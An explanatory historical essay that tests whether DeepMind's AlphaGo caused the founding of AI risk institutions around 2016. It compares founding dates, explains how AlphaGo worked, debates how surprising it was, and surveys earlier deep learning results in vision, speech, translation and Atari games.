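# AlphaGo and the founding of AI risk institutions in 2015 and 2016

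## Which AI risk institutions were founded around 2016, and what would show that AlphaGo caused them?

Between 2012 and early 2017, concern about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) grew from the interest of a few small groups into a field with university centres, a large funder, company safety teams, government inquiries and written principles. These institutions dealt, wholly or in part, with AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. AI improved quickly in the same years. The most famous result came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Many of the institutions appeared in the months after the match, so the match may have contributed to their founding. Testing this requires a list of dates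 and care in choosing which dates to use.

### The main terms

An AI system can cause harm by doing exactly what someone told it to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a household robot that is told to clean the bath and wipes it with the mother's white dress, because it lacks the information that a clean dress matters more than a clean bath. Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, describes research on it as training systems to understand what a human really wants, rather than rely only on their initial programming. AI safety is a broader term for research and policy work, including work on value alignment, meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

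Much of the worry in those years was about AI systems that nobody had yet built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. The American funder Open Philanthropy preferred the term "transformative AI". Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defines this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be more inclusive than AGI.

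Most of the progress that people were reacting to came from two techniques, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are many layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections. As a network processes pictures, the connections adjust and useful features form in its layers, without anyone having to write down what a cat looks like. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, so that moves which lead to a win become more likely next time. AlphaGo combined the two. Silver and Hassabis (2016) stressed in *AlphaGo* that the methods were general-purpose, which is why a board game could bear on AI risk. AlphaGo was one of many capability results, which are published demonstrations that an AI system can do something it could not do before.

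### Who worked on AI risk before 2014

The field of AI risk was tiny. The Oxford Martin School set up the Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2005, according to the school's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). In California, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 under another name, worked on the mathematics of value alignment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent much of his time urging others to take AI risk seriously. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who was startled to hear such views from someone so successful in the computer industry, as Hebden (2015) recounts in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*. That conversation led Tallinn and Price to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge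 with the astronomer Martin Rees. They announced it before it had premises or long-term funding, and Tallinn's seed donation paid for setting it up, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*.

### The dates

Three AlphaGo dates matter here. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a private match in London on 5–9 October 2015. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, the day *Nature* published the research. Silver and Hassabis's piece and PBS's *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game* (2016) are both dated that day. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match held from 9 to 15 March 2016.

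The table compares thirteen institutions and initiatives with those dates, in order of public announcement. A dash in the second column means that separate evidence is needed to date the start of planning, not that planning began at the launch.

| Institution or event | First known plan | Public announcement | Opening or first work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER, Cambridge | 2011 | November 2012 | Summer 2015 (first three postdoctoral researchers due) |
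| Future of Life Institute (FLI), Boston | March 2014 | 24 May 2014 | May 2014 |
| FLI's AI grants programme | January 2015 | 15 January 2015 | 1 July 2015 (awards) |
| *AlphaGo beats Fan Hui in private* | | *5–9 October 2015* | |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | After the call for bids of 10 December 2014 | 3 December 2015 | October 2016 (director due); April 2017 (researchers due) |
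| OpenAI, San Francisco | May–June 2015 | 11 December 2015 | January 2016 |
| *DeepMind publishes AlphaGo* | | *27 January 2016* | |
| *AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol* | | *9–15 March 2016* | |
| UK House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI | — | Late March 2016 | October 2016 (report) |
| Ethics initiative of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body | — | April 2016 | December 2016 (first draft guidelines) |
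| Open Philanthropy's AI programme | By 17 September 2015 | 29 April 2016 | During 2016 |
| White House review of AI | — | May 2016 | October 2016 (report) |
| Safety teams at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI | — | June 2016 (shared research agenda) | No single date |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 2016, after earlier talks | 29 August 2016 | August 2016 |
| Partnership on AI, a body set up by large technology companies | — | 28 September 2016 | Early 2017 (first board meeting) |
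| Asilomar conference and AI principles | — | January 2017 | 3–8 January 2017 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Future of Life Institute's *Our history* puts FLI's founding in May 2014, while *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, a wiki page, gives March. The safety teams had no formal founding, and June 2016 is only when researchers from Google and OpenAI, with academic colleagues, published a joint list of problems to work on.

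Of the thirteen launches in the table, three were announced before AlphaGo's private win over Fan Hui and ten after it. Five were announced before the AlphaGo paper was published and eight after the match, with none in the six weeks between. The total depends partly on how we count, since treating the grants programme as part of FLI would reduce the five to four. On these numbers AlphaGo looks like a turning point, with eight launches in the ten months after the match, compared with five in the forty months before it.

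Sorting the same rows by first known plan shows that six were under way before October 2015: the three already public, plus OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's programme and, almost certainly, the Leverhulme Centre. Open Philanthropy is the clearest case. It announced AI risk as a major priority six weeks after the match, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016). But GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) shows that by 17 September 2015, three weeks before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the staff had already raised the priority of the cause and were considering a full-time hire for it. Sorting by opening date has the opposite effect, moving the Leverhulme Centre from before the match to seven months after it, though nobody changed their mind in between.

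OpenAI took about six months to go from its first dated plan to its public launch. According to *Timeline of OpenAI*, another wiki page, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were discussing a "Manhattan Project" for AI by email in May and June 2015, and Altman held a recruiting dinner around July. The Leverhulme Centre took just under a year from the funder's call to the award. If the match had prompted people to start new institutions from nothing, the first launches would have come in mid-September 2016 at OpenAI's pace, and only the Partnership on AI and Asilomar appear in the table that late. At the Leverhulme Centre's pace, they would have come in March 2017, after everything in the table. The cluster of launches between March and August 2016 came too soon after the match to have started from nothing at either pace.

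That calculation doesn't apply to every entry, because some can be set up much faster. A parliamentary committee can open an inquiry within weeks, since it already has members, staff and a budget. FLI went from founding to launch event in two months. The match could most easily have affected the entries that needed little notice, especially the government inquiries and the IEEE initiative. No planning dates are known for these, which leaves a real gap in the argument that AlphaGo didn't cause them.

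### Four tests

AlphaGo can have caused an institution's founding only if it came first, and the relevant AlphaGo date depends on who knew what. The public could not have reacted to the Fan Hui match before 27 January 2016, but people close to DeepMind could. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so at least one of OpenAI's founders was in a position to hear about the work early. Using the January date for OpenAI could therefore wrongly rule out AlphaGo's influence, and the comparison has to be with October 2015 or even earlier. Being founded after AlphaGo also proves very little, since almost anything new in AI in 2016 came after it.

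A stricter check is lead time, meaning whether the planning, as well as the launch, came after the event. Where no early plan survives, the lead times of similar institutions give a rough estimate of when planning began. This check can miss an event's effect on funding, because an idea can go without money for years until an event helps release it. CSER had a founding conversation in 2011 and a public announcement in 2012, but its first three researchers were not due until the summer of 2015. An event in 2014 could therefore have determined whether CSER ever had a staff, even though it came too late to inspire the idea.

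The reasons that people wrote down at the time deserve more weight than later recollections, because people looking back now know how AI turned out. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, the laboratory that built AlphaGo, credits the match with opening the modern era of AI. He made that judgement ten years later, and it concerns AI research, not AI risk institutions. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) attributes the growing interest of 2015 to the response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January of that year. MIRI doubled its core research team in 2015, so there was already growth before the public had heard of AlphaGo. However, contemporary press releases flatter donors, and a grant write-up may leave out whatever made the topic feel urgent. When such a document does not mention AlphaGo, that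 is evidence against an important role for it, though weaker than a stated reason would be in favour of another cause.

The last test is to ask what would probably have happened without AlphaGo if everything else had stayed the same. Documents sometimes help by showing what an institution could not have done without. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) reports that Russell would not have planned to announce a centre of CHAI's kind without substantial new funding, and that the funder knew of no one else likely to provide it soon. CHAI therefore probably would not have opened in August 2016 without Open Philanthropy's $5,555,550. Whether it would have opened without AlphaGo depends on whether Open Philanthropy's decision rested on AlphaGo, which brings the inquiry back to September 2015. Arguments of this type often lead towards a supply-side explanation,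 which credits growth more to newly available money, people and organisations than to new evidence of danger.

### What kind of cause could AlphaGo have been?

People usually treat AlphaGo as what public policy scholars call a focusing event, a sudden event that draws attention to a problem and can lead to action. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea through cases such as earthquakes and oil spills, added that the event should be rare, should do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and should become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time.

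AlphaGo only partly fits the idea of a focusing event. Its private win over Fan Hui could not have been one in October 2015, because almost nobody knew about it then. The match in March 2016 reached a wide audience at once, which Hassabis puts at over 200 million people, but it had been scheduled since January, so only the result could be a surprise. It also harmed nobody. An oil spill is an example of the problem it draws attention to, but a win at Go is a warning only to someone who already accepts the argument that general-purpose learning methods could lead to dangerous machines. Any account of the match as a focusing event for AI risk therefore also has to include the people who had been making that argument since before 2014.

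The claim that AlphaGo mattered can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no use to another.

The strongest claim is that the match caused the foundings, meaning that without it most of these institutions would not exist or would have been founded years later. If so, planning should mostly have begun after 15 March 2016, and the founders' own documents should mention the match. Six of the institutions in the table, about half, were already planned before the match, which rules out the claim for them.

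Another claim is that deep learning in general caused them, with AlphaGo as one result in a long run. Documents from before AlphaGo's publication give this some support. OpenAI's launch text, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, cites outstanding deep learning results in image object recognition, machine translation and speech recognition. It mentions chess only as a problem whose solution turned out less general than people had hoped. This claim is much harder to test than the one about the match. Deep learning advanced over many years, so the order of events can hardly refute it. The claim also fits any document that mentions technical progress, including documents that would have appeared anyway.

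The most modest claim is that the same institutions were coming anyway, and the AlphaGo match only brought some of them forward or made them bigger. Evidence for this would be a timetable from before March 2016 and a faster one from after. *Timeline of OpenAI* comes close to offering this. Its entry for the match describes OpenAI's leaders urging faster hiring and higher pay in direct response to DeepMind's growing dominance. But the exchanges about pay listed on the same page date from 11 December 2015, when Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the new staff, and from 21 February 2016. Both predate the match, and the December exchange also predates the *Nature* paper. The match may have intensified a real rivalry, but these emails cannot show that it did.

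### The Leverhulme Centre as a worked example

The tests are easy to apply to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence because its funder kept to a public schedule. The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the centre on 3 December 2015, with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The announcement came eight weeks after AlphaGo's private win over Fan Hui, eight weeks before that win was published and fourteen weeks before the match against Lee Sedol. The match therefore cannot have caused the centre's founding, though there is a slim possibility that news of Fan Hui's defeat leaked to Cambridge in October.

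The competition's timing fills most of that gap. It was already open in January 2015, when Leverhulme Trust's *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) invited one bid from each university. Cambridge's selection process is less well documented than that of another university, which a research manager describes in Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015). The Trust announced the competition on 10 December 2014, academics at that university had a month and a half to propose ideas, ten teams did, and a panel had chosen the university's bid by mid-March. If Cambridge followed a similar calendar, its proposal was about AI well before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

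Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, describes the centre as building on the agenda of the Puerto Rico conference and the work of existing groups, and thanks Musk for his grants to the field. The accompanying news release calls the centre a response to the Leverhulme Trust's request for "bold, disruptive thinking". Neither mentions games, but Zoubin Ghahramani, the deputy director, pointed to progress in machine learning, citing machines with near-human abilities in recognising images, translating languages and driving cars.

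The centre would almost certainly have been founded without AlphaGo. Whether it would have been founded without deep learning is less clear. The Trust had named no subject, so its £10 million would have gone to some centre whatever the state of AI, but not necessarily to one about AI. Ghahramani's remark suggests that recent progress helped to make the case for the AI proposal. The existence of CSER also helped. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) records that its staff developed the proposal. There is also little evidence that AlphaGo sped up the founding, since the December 2015 announcement had already scheduled the director's arrival for October 2016 and the first research posts for April 2017.

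## What did AlphaGo achieve, and how surprising was it?

How much AlphaGo contributed to the founding of AI risk institutions depends partly on how surprising it was, since a result everyone expected would have given nobody a new reason to worry about AI. In 2016, people who followed the field closely disagreed about how surprising it was. Much of the disagreement concerns how the program worked and how much hardware it needed.

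### Why Go was hard for computers

The rules of Go are simple. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through a vast number of possible move sequences and scored the resulting positions. Neither the search nor the scoring worked well in Go.

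In Go, the number of possible move sequences grows too fast for a program to search them all. A player has an average of 250 available moves in Go and 35 in chess, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, a 2016 blog post by AlphaGo team member Schrittwieser. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Go positions are also harder to score. A chess program can score a position fairly well by adding up the pieces, but Go programmers struggled to find any reasonable formula for describing a board, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017).

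Around 2007 programmers got round the scoring problem with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game out to the end many times, largely at random, and favors the moves that lead to the most wins. This suits Go because a move only adds a stone to an empty point, so random games are easy to generate. Programs improved greatly, but then progress slowed. In 2013 one of the best, Crazy Stone, beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start, and Schrittwieser notes that no program surpassed that result before AlphaGo.

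### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search but used neural networks to guide it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) described two main networks.

The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict strong humans' moves, using about 160,000 games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) reports that the training set had 28.4 million positions, all from KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen before, compared with a previous record of 44%.

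A copy of the network then improved through reinforcement learning, by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the random choice kept the training stable. The improved copy won 80% of its games against the original, according to *AlphaGo tutorial slides*. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that used tree search.

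The value network takes a position and returns a single number, an estimate of who will win. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a network trained on whole games can memorise the games without learning to judge positions.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts by repeating four steps many thousands of times for each move:

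1. Starting from the current position, it followed the moves with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. The bonus first steers the search towards moves a strong human might consider, then fades as evidence comes in.
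2. When it reached a position at the edge of the tree, it expanded the tree there, using the policy network's probabilities for the possible next moves.
3. It scored the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end by a faster, cruder policy.
4. It passed the score back along the path and updated the average for each move on it.

AlphaGo then played the move it had tried most often.

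AlphaGo's parts worked much better together than separately. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts Crazy Stone slightly below 2,000. AlphaGo reached roughly 2,200 when it scored positions with the value network alone, 2,400 with the quick games alone and nearly 3,000 with everything combined. According to the same book, although the self-play copy was the stronger player by itself, the search surprisingly worked better when the original, human-imitating network suggested the moves. Self-play mattered mainly because it supplied the games for training the value network.

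The 2015 program therefore depended more on human play than the phrase "general-purpose" suggests. It also used some features the team designed by hand for Go.

### The matches

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs. The version that played Fan Hui in October 2015 ran on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in deep learning. It beat Fan 5–0 in the formal games and 3–2 in informal games with less time per move, winning eight of ten overall.

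Fan held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, a long way below the best players in Asia. Stuart Russell told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that it was hard to say whether the result was as big as Kasparov's defeat. But Russell added that he couldn't confidently predict that humans would stay ahead for much longer, because Fan hadn't won a single game. Lee Sedol recalls in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) that he expected an easy victory when Google invited him.

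Lee lost the first three games in March 2016. In the second, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but the stone proved to be well placed about a hundred moves later. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected 78th move. AlphaGo's networks had not rated that move as likely, so its search was poorly prepared for it. AlphaGo won the fifth game.

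Two results in 2017 confirmed that AlphaGo was stronger than the best human players. In May an improved version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. In October DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. After three days of self-play, it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. A version trained for longer won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke.

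### Did AlphaGo come a decade early?

The claim that AlphaGo arrived a decade early began with DeepMind. On the day the AlphaGo paper was published, Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. Hassabis repeated the claim in March 2026, writing that AlphaGo reached its milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". The claim is now standard in textbooks and in Lee's own recollections. But all these statements were made after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so forecasts from before that match are a better test.

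Miles Brundage (2016), a researcher who studied AI forecasting, collected several of them in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay he wrote between the two matches, in February 2016. The table lists his examples beside a remark from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Compared with the Lee Sedol match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Superhuman play in four years, from the trend | Match came about a year late |
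| Rémi Coulom, creator of Crazy Stone | 2014 | About ten years | About eight years early |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Champion beaten in about a decade, if programs kept gaining one rank a year | About eight years early |
| Michael Bowling, poker AI researcher | 2015 | Superhuman play in five years at most | Within his limit |

Some well-informed people did believe the ten-year figure, but it wasn't a consensus. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts about Go, and suggested that the claim rested on cherry-picked opinions. He also reported that game AI specialists had met about a year earlier and generally agreed that progress could speed up if Google or someone else made a concerted effort, as Google did.

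Go programs were already improving faster, too. Two researchers at Facebook had added deep learning to a Go program called darkforest, which gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months. An experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly reached the seventh amateur rank in January 2016, reportedly also using neural networks. Neither was close to beating a top professional, but someone following computer Go that winter would have expected faster progress than the results up to 2014 suggested.

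Brundage's main objection was that AlphaGo lost most of its lead over earlier programs when it ran on less hardware. DeepMind had tested it on machines of different sizes, allowing two seconds per move. With one GPU its rating was about 2,180, only slightly better than Crazy Stone or Zen. With eight GPUs it was 2,890, and with 280 it was 3,168. AlphaGo also had a large collection of human games and 15 to 20 people working on it, while rivals had one or two people. Brundage concluded that observers should be at least slightly less impressed until they had adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

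This is a good argument against treating AlphaGo as a sudden leap in algorithms, but it doesn't explain everything. Without any search, AlphaGo's policy network could beat the best earlier programs, as Brundage himself pointed out. DeepMind later rated the October version at 3,144 and the March version at 3,739, a 595-point difference that means the newer version should win about 97% of games between them. These ratings may overstate progress against humans, since they come partly from versions of AlphaGo playing each other. Even so, the two versions used a similar amount of computing power, so most of that five-month gain must have come from better training and design.

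AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, measures how abrupt an advance is by counting the years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived all at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls ten to a hundred years a "moderate" discontinuity and anything more a "large" one. At Bostrom's rate of one rank a year, AlphaGo was about eight years early, just short of the lower threshold. Measured from the plateau after 2013, when programs had almost stopped improving, it would pass easily. The result depends on which years of computer Go are used as the trend. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years in the best chess program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was four years.

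Progress looks slow over a longer period. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that computers took more than 30 years to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player, and that they reached the top level in 2017.

In May 2016, two months after the Lee match, Karnofsky wrote that it was "debatable" whether AlphaGo's performance should have been considered surprising, given the investment and hardware involved. He and Hassabis were making different comparisons. Hassabis compared the date of the win with the date many experts had expected, and by that measure AlphaGo was early, though less than a full decade early for the forecasts in the table. Karnofsky asked whether the result was surprising given the resources DeepMind had used, and the case for surprise is weaker by that measure. His caution carries more weight because he was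 explaining why Open Philanthropy took advanced AI seriously, and a shocking result would have helped his argument.

AlphaGo's success can be worrying even if it was an entirely predictable return on a large investment. Brundage noted that extra hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional level, which suggests that the range of human skill is fairly narrow. If so, a company that decided to spend enough could cross that range quickly in some other field.

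### Who knew about the Fan Hui match before January 2016?

Few people knew about the October match before *Nature* published the paper. They included Fan Hui and the DeepMind team, and must have included the journal's editors and reviewers. DeepMind's 27 January announcement quotes Lee, so he had accepted the challenge by then and knew at least that Google had a program it thought worth testing against him.

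The best-documented link to any of the new institutions is Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director and a co-author of the *Nature* paper. He therefore knew about the project, and very probably about the result, some time before the public did. But his authorship doesn't show when he learned of the result. The paper reports the match, so the final text must date from after 9 October, but he could have made his contribution earlier. In any case, Fan Hui's defeat came several months after the first emails about OpenAI, which were sent in May and June.

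Early knowledge of the project is harder to rule out as an influence. DeepMind had been working on Go since about 2014, and a colleague could have seen that the work was going well long before October 2015. This knowledge would have been one part of a general impression that deep learning was advancing fast, and its effect probably can't be separated from the rest.

### How people already worried about AI risk reacted

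Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, reacted the most strongly. On 27 January 2016 he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained before advanced AI, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars. He had already told people privately that a neural network performing far above the trend at Go would be a warning. He was alarmed mainly by the implication that fairly simple learning methods might be close to whatever makes human intelligence so general. In September he wrote that AlphaGo's existence was still "blowing my mind".

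Others who took the risk seriously were calmer. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, told Conn that many experts had not expected AI to master Go within the next decade. But Bostrom called the technology "very much continuous" with several years of earlier work, in an interview quoted by Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016). Bostrom had written the decade forecast himself, so he could accept that AlphaGo had come early without thinking its methods were new.

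AlphaGo also revived an old argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who had once shared a blog. Yudkowsky thought that a few key insights could let one AI project get far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across many teams. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo supported his side, and Hanson replied on *Overcoming Bias*, where readers discussed the game that Lee had won. Yudkowsky had suggested that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", but one commenter thought it was simply somewhat better than Lee. The results of 2017 favoured Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's strength, or at least on how soon it would be far stronger than any human. They did much less to settle the larger argument, which was about AI in general and not a single game.

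Yudkowsky later based his case on the break in the trend, arguing in a passage quoted by *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology and still "broke trends on Go performance". Brundage's analysis is the natural reply, since he traces much of the break to spending and hardware. But neither man denied that a modest change in method, combined with a large budget, had produced a very large change in ability.

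In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described a well-known psychology experiment in which people in a room that fills with smoke often fail to react if those around them stay calm. He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thought no event would do the same for AGI, because people would always be able to dispute what it meant. If he was right, AlphaGo could at most have been a warning sign that people could dispute, and the dispute about hardware and trends shows how easily they could explain it away.

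### Did AI researchers change their minds?

Surveys could in principle show whether AlphaGo changed opinion among AI researchers in general. Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, and Katja Grace and colleagues ran another in 2016, a few months after the Lee match. Slate Star Codex, a blog that often discussed AI risk, compared the two surveys.

Surveys from before and after AlphaGo give no sign that it made researchers expect advanced AI sooner. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040 for the full sample and 2050 for the leading researchers within it. The 352 researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' later survey gave 2062 on one wording and 2139 on another.

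However, the surveys are an imperfect before-and-after comparison. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, while Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. The second standard is much harder to meet, so later dates are unsurprising. The earlier sample also included people from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, who were probably more likely to expect rapid progress. Answers to two wordings of nearly the same question also differed by 77 years, which suggests that many respondents had no firm view for AlphaGo to change.

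Researchers' estimates of the danger also changed little. The leading researchers in the first survey gave an 8% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, and respondents to the second gave 5%. In the second survey, 47% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, which was useful support for anyone founding an institution in 2016. But there is no comparable figure from before AlphaGo, and four years of rapid progress in deep learning and extensive public argument about AI risk could also have influenced the answers.

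## What had deep learning shown before AlphaGo, and whom did it worry?

By the time AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, deep learning had produced several years of striking results in vision, speech, games and language. Karnofsky's May 2016 post on advanced AI includes a list of them by Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk, and AlphaGo is only one item. Dewey relied on the impressions of Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy. They judged what had impressed academic specialists, so the list leaves out more famous feats such as self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The list is a good guide to which results mattered to people concerned about AI risk.

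### Images

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an annual contest, first held in 2010, that used part of the collection. Each team trained a program on the same set of about 1.2 million pictures. The program then had five guesses to identify the object in each picture it had not seen before, choosing from 1,000 categories. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

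The winning error in the ImageNet challenge was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, when teams still designed by hand the features their programs looked for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network with 60 million adjustable values and cut the error to 16.4%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own history, gives the runner-up's error as 26.2%. Both teams had the same task in the same year, so most of the ten-point gap probably came from the network and the graphics processors that made it practical to train. Most teams then switched to deep networks, and the error fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the networks behind the 2015 result, which were up to 152 layers deep.

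Dewey's list compares the 2015 result with a trained human's error of 5.1%. That figure comes from one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500. A second person, with less practice, got 12% wrong. About 37% of the first person's mistakes concerned fine distinctions, such as those among more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. About a fifth of the mistakes made by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the first person's mistakes. Beating 5.1% therefore meant outdoing one diligent person at a task that rewards memorising categories, which isn't the same as seeing better than people do.

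### Speech, translation and captions

The usual test for speech recognition was Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers, and the usual measure was the word error rate, roughly the share of words that a program gets wrong. On Dewey's list, this rate fell from about 24% to about 16% in 2011, and to about 8% by 2015. The 2011 figures come from *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011), in which Microsoft researchers replaced one component of a speech system with a deep network. With the same 309 hours of training calls, the error rate dropped from 23.6% to 16.1%. Microsoft's best system of the older kind had already reached 17.1%, but it used seven times as much data and several extra processing steps.

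Saon, Kuo and colleagues reported an error rate of 8.0% in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). They cited rates of 43% in 1995 and 15.2% in 2004 with older methods, so speech recognition had improved a great deal before deep learning, though the tests weren't all identical. They put human error at about 4% and expected machines to match it within a decade. Seventeen months later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported 5.8% for a Microsoft system and 5.9% for professional transcribers in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). The claim of parity came so soon partly because Microsoft's estimate of human error was higher, and 5.8% would still have been worse than IBM's estimate of 4%. IBM researchers disputed the claim in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), although their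 own system had by then reached 5.5%.

Deep learning also spread to language. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained one network to turn an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another to write a French sentence from that list. The pair scored 34.8 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with human translations. A standard phrase-matching system scored 33.3, and the best conventional system scored 37.0, according to *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014). But very little in the networks' design was specific to translation, and *Show and Tell* (2014) used a similar approach to caption photographs.

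The caption results show the limits of such scores. The program outscored people by 27.7 to 21.7 on one version of BLEU, but people scored higher on another automatic measure, by 25.2 to 23.7. The BLEU score probably misses something about captions, since it ranks the program's well above people's. Karnofsky accepted that these newer applications had rarely matched human performance, but valued them as a sign that deep learning might work on many kinds of problem.

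### DeepMind's Atari player

The result most directly relevant to AI risk was about video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program, the deep Q-network (DQN), that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of them and an expert human at three. *Nature* published a larger study, covering 49 games, on 26 February 2015. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half of the games, it exceeded 75% of a professional tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

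DQN takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk and in shades of grey, and gives a number for each possible joystick action. This number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total score to come if the player takes action *a* in situation *s*. Training moves the estimate towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the next possible actions *a*′. The discount *γ* makes points count for less the later they arrive. Because each estimate draws on the next one, an action can gain value from points that arrive many steps later. The program usually picks the action with the highest number, but sometimes acts at random to find out what happens. It also stores its past play and trains on random samples of it, since successive frames are too similar to learn from in order. In Breakout, a game about knocking down a wall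 with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around behind the wall.

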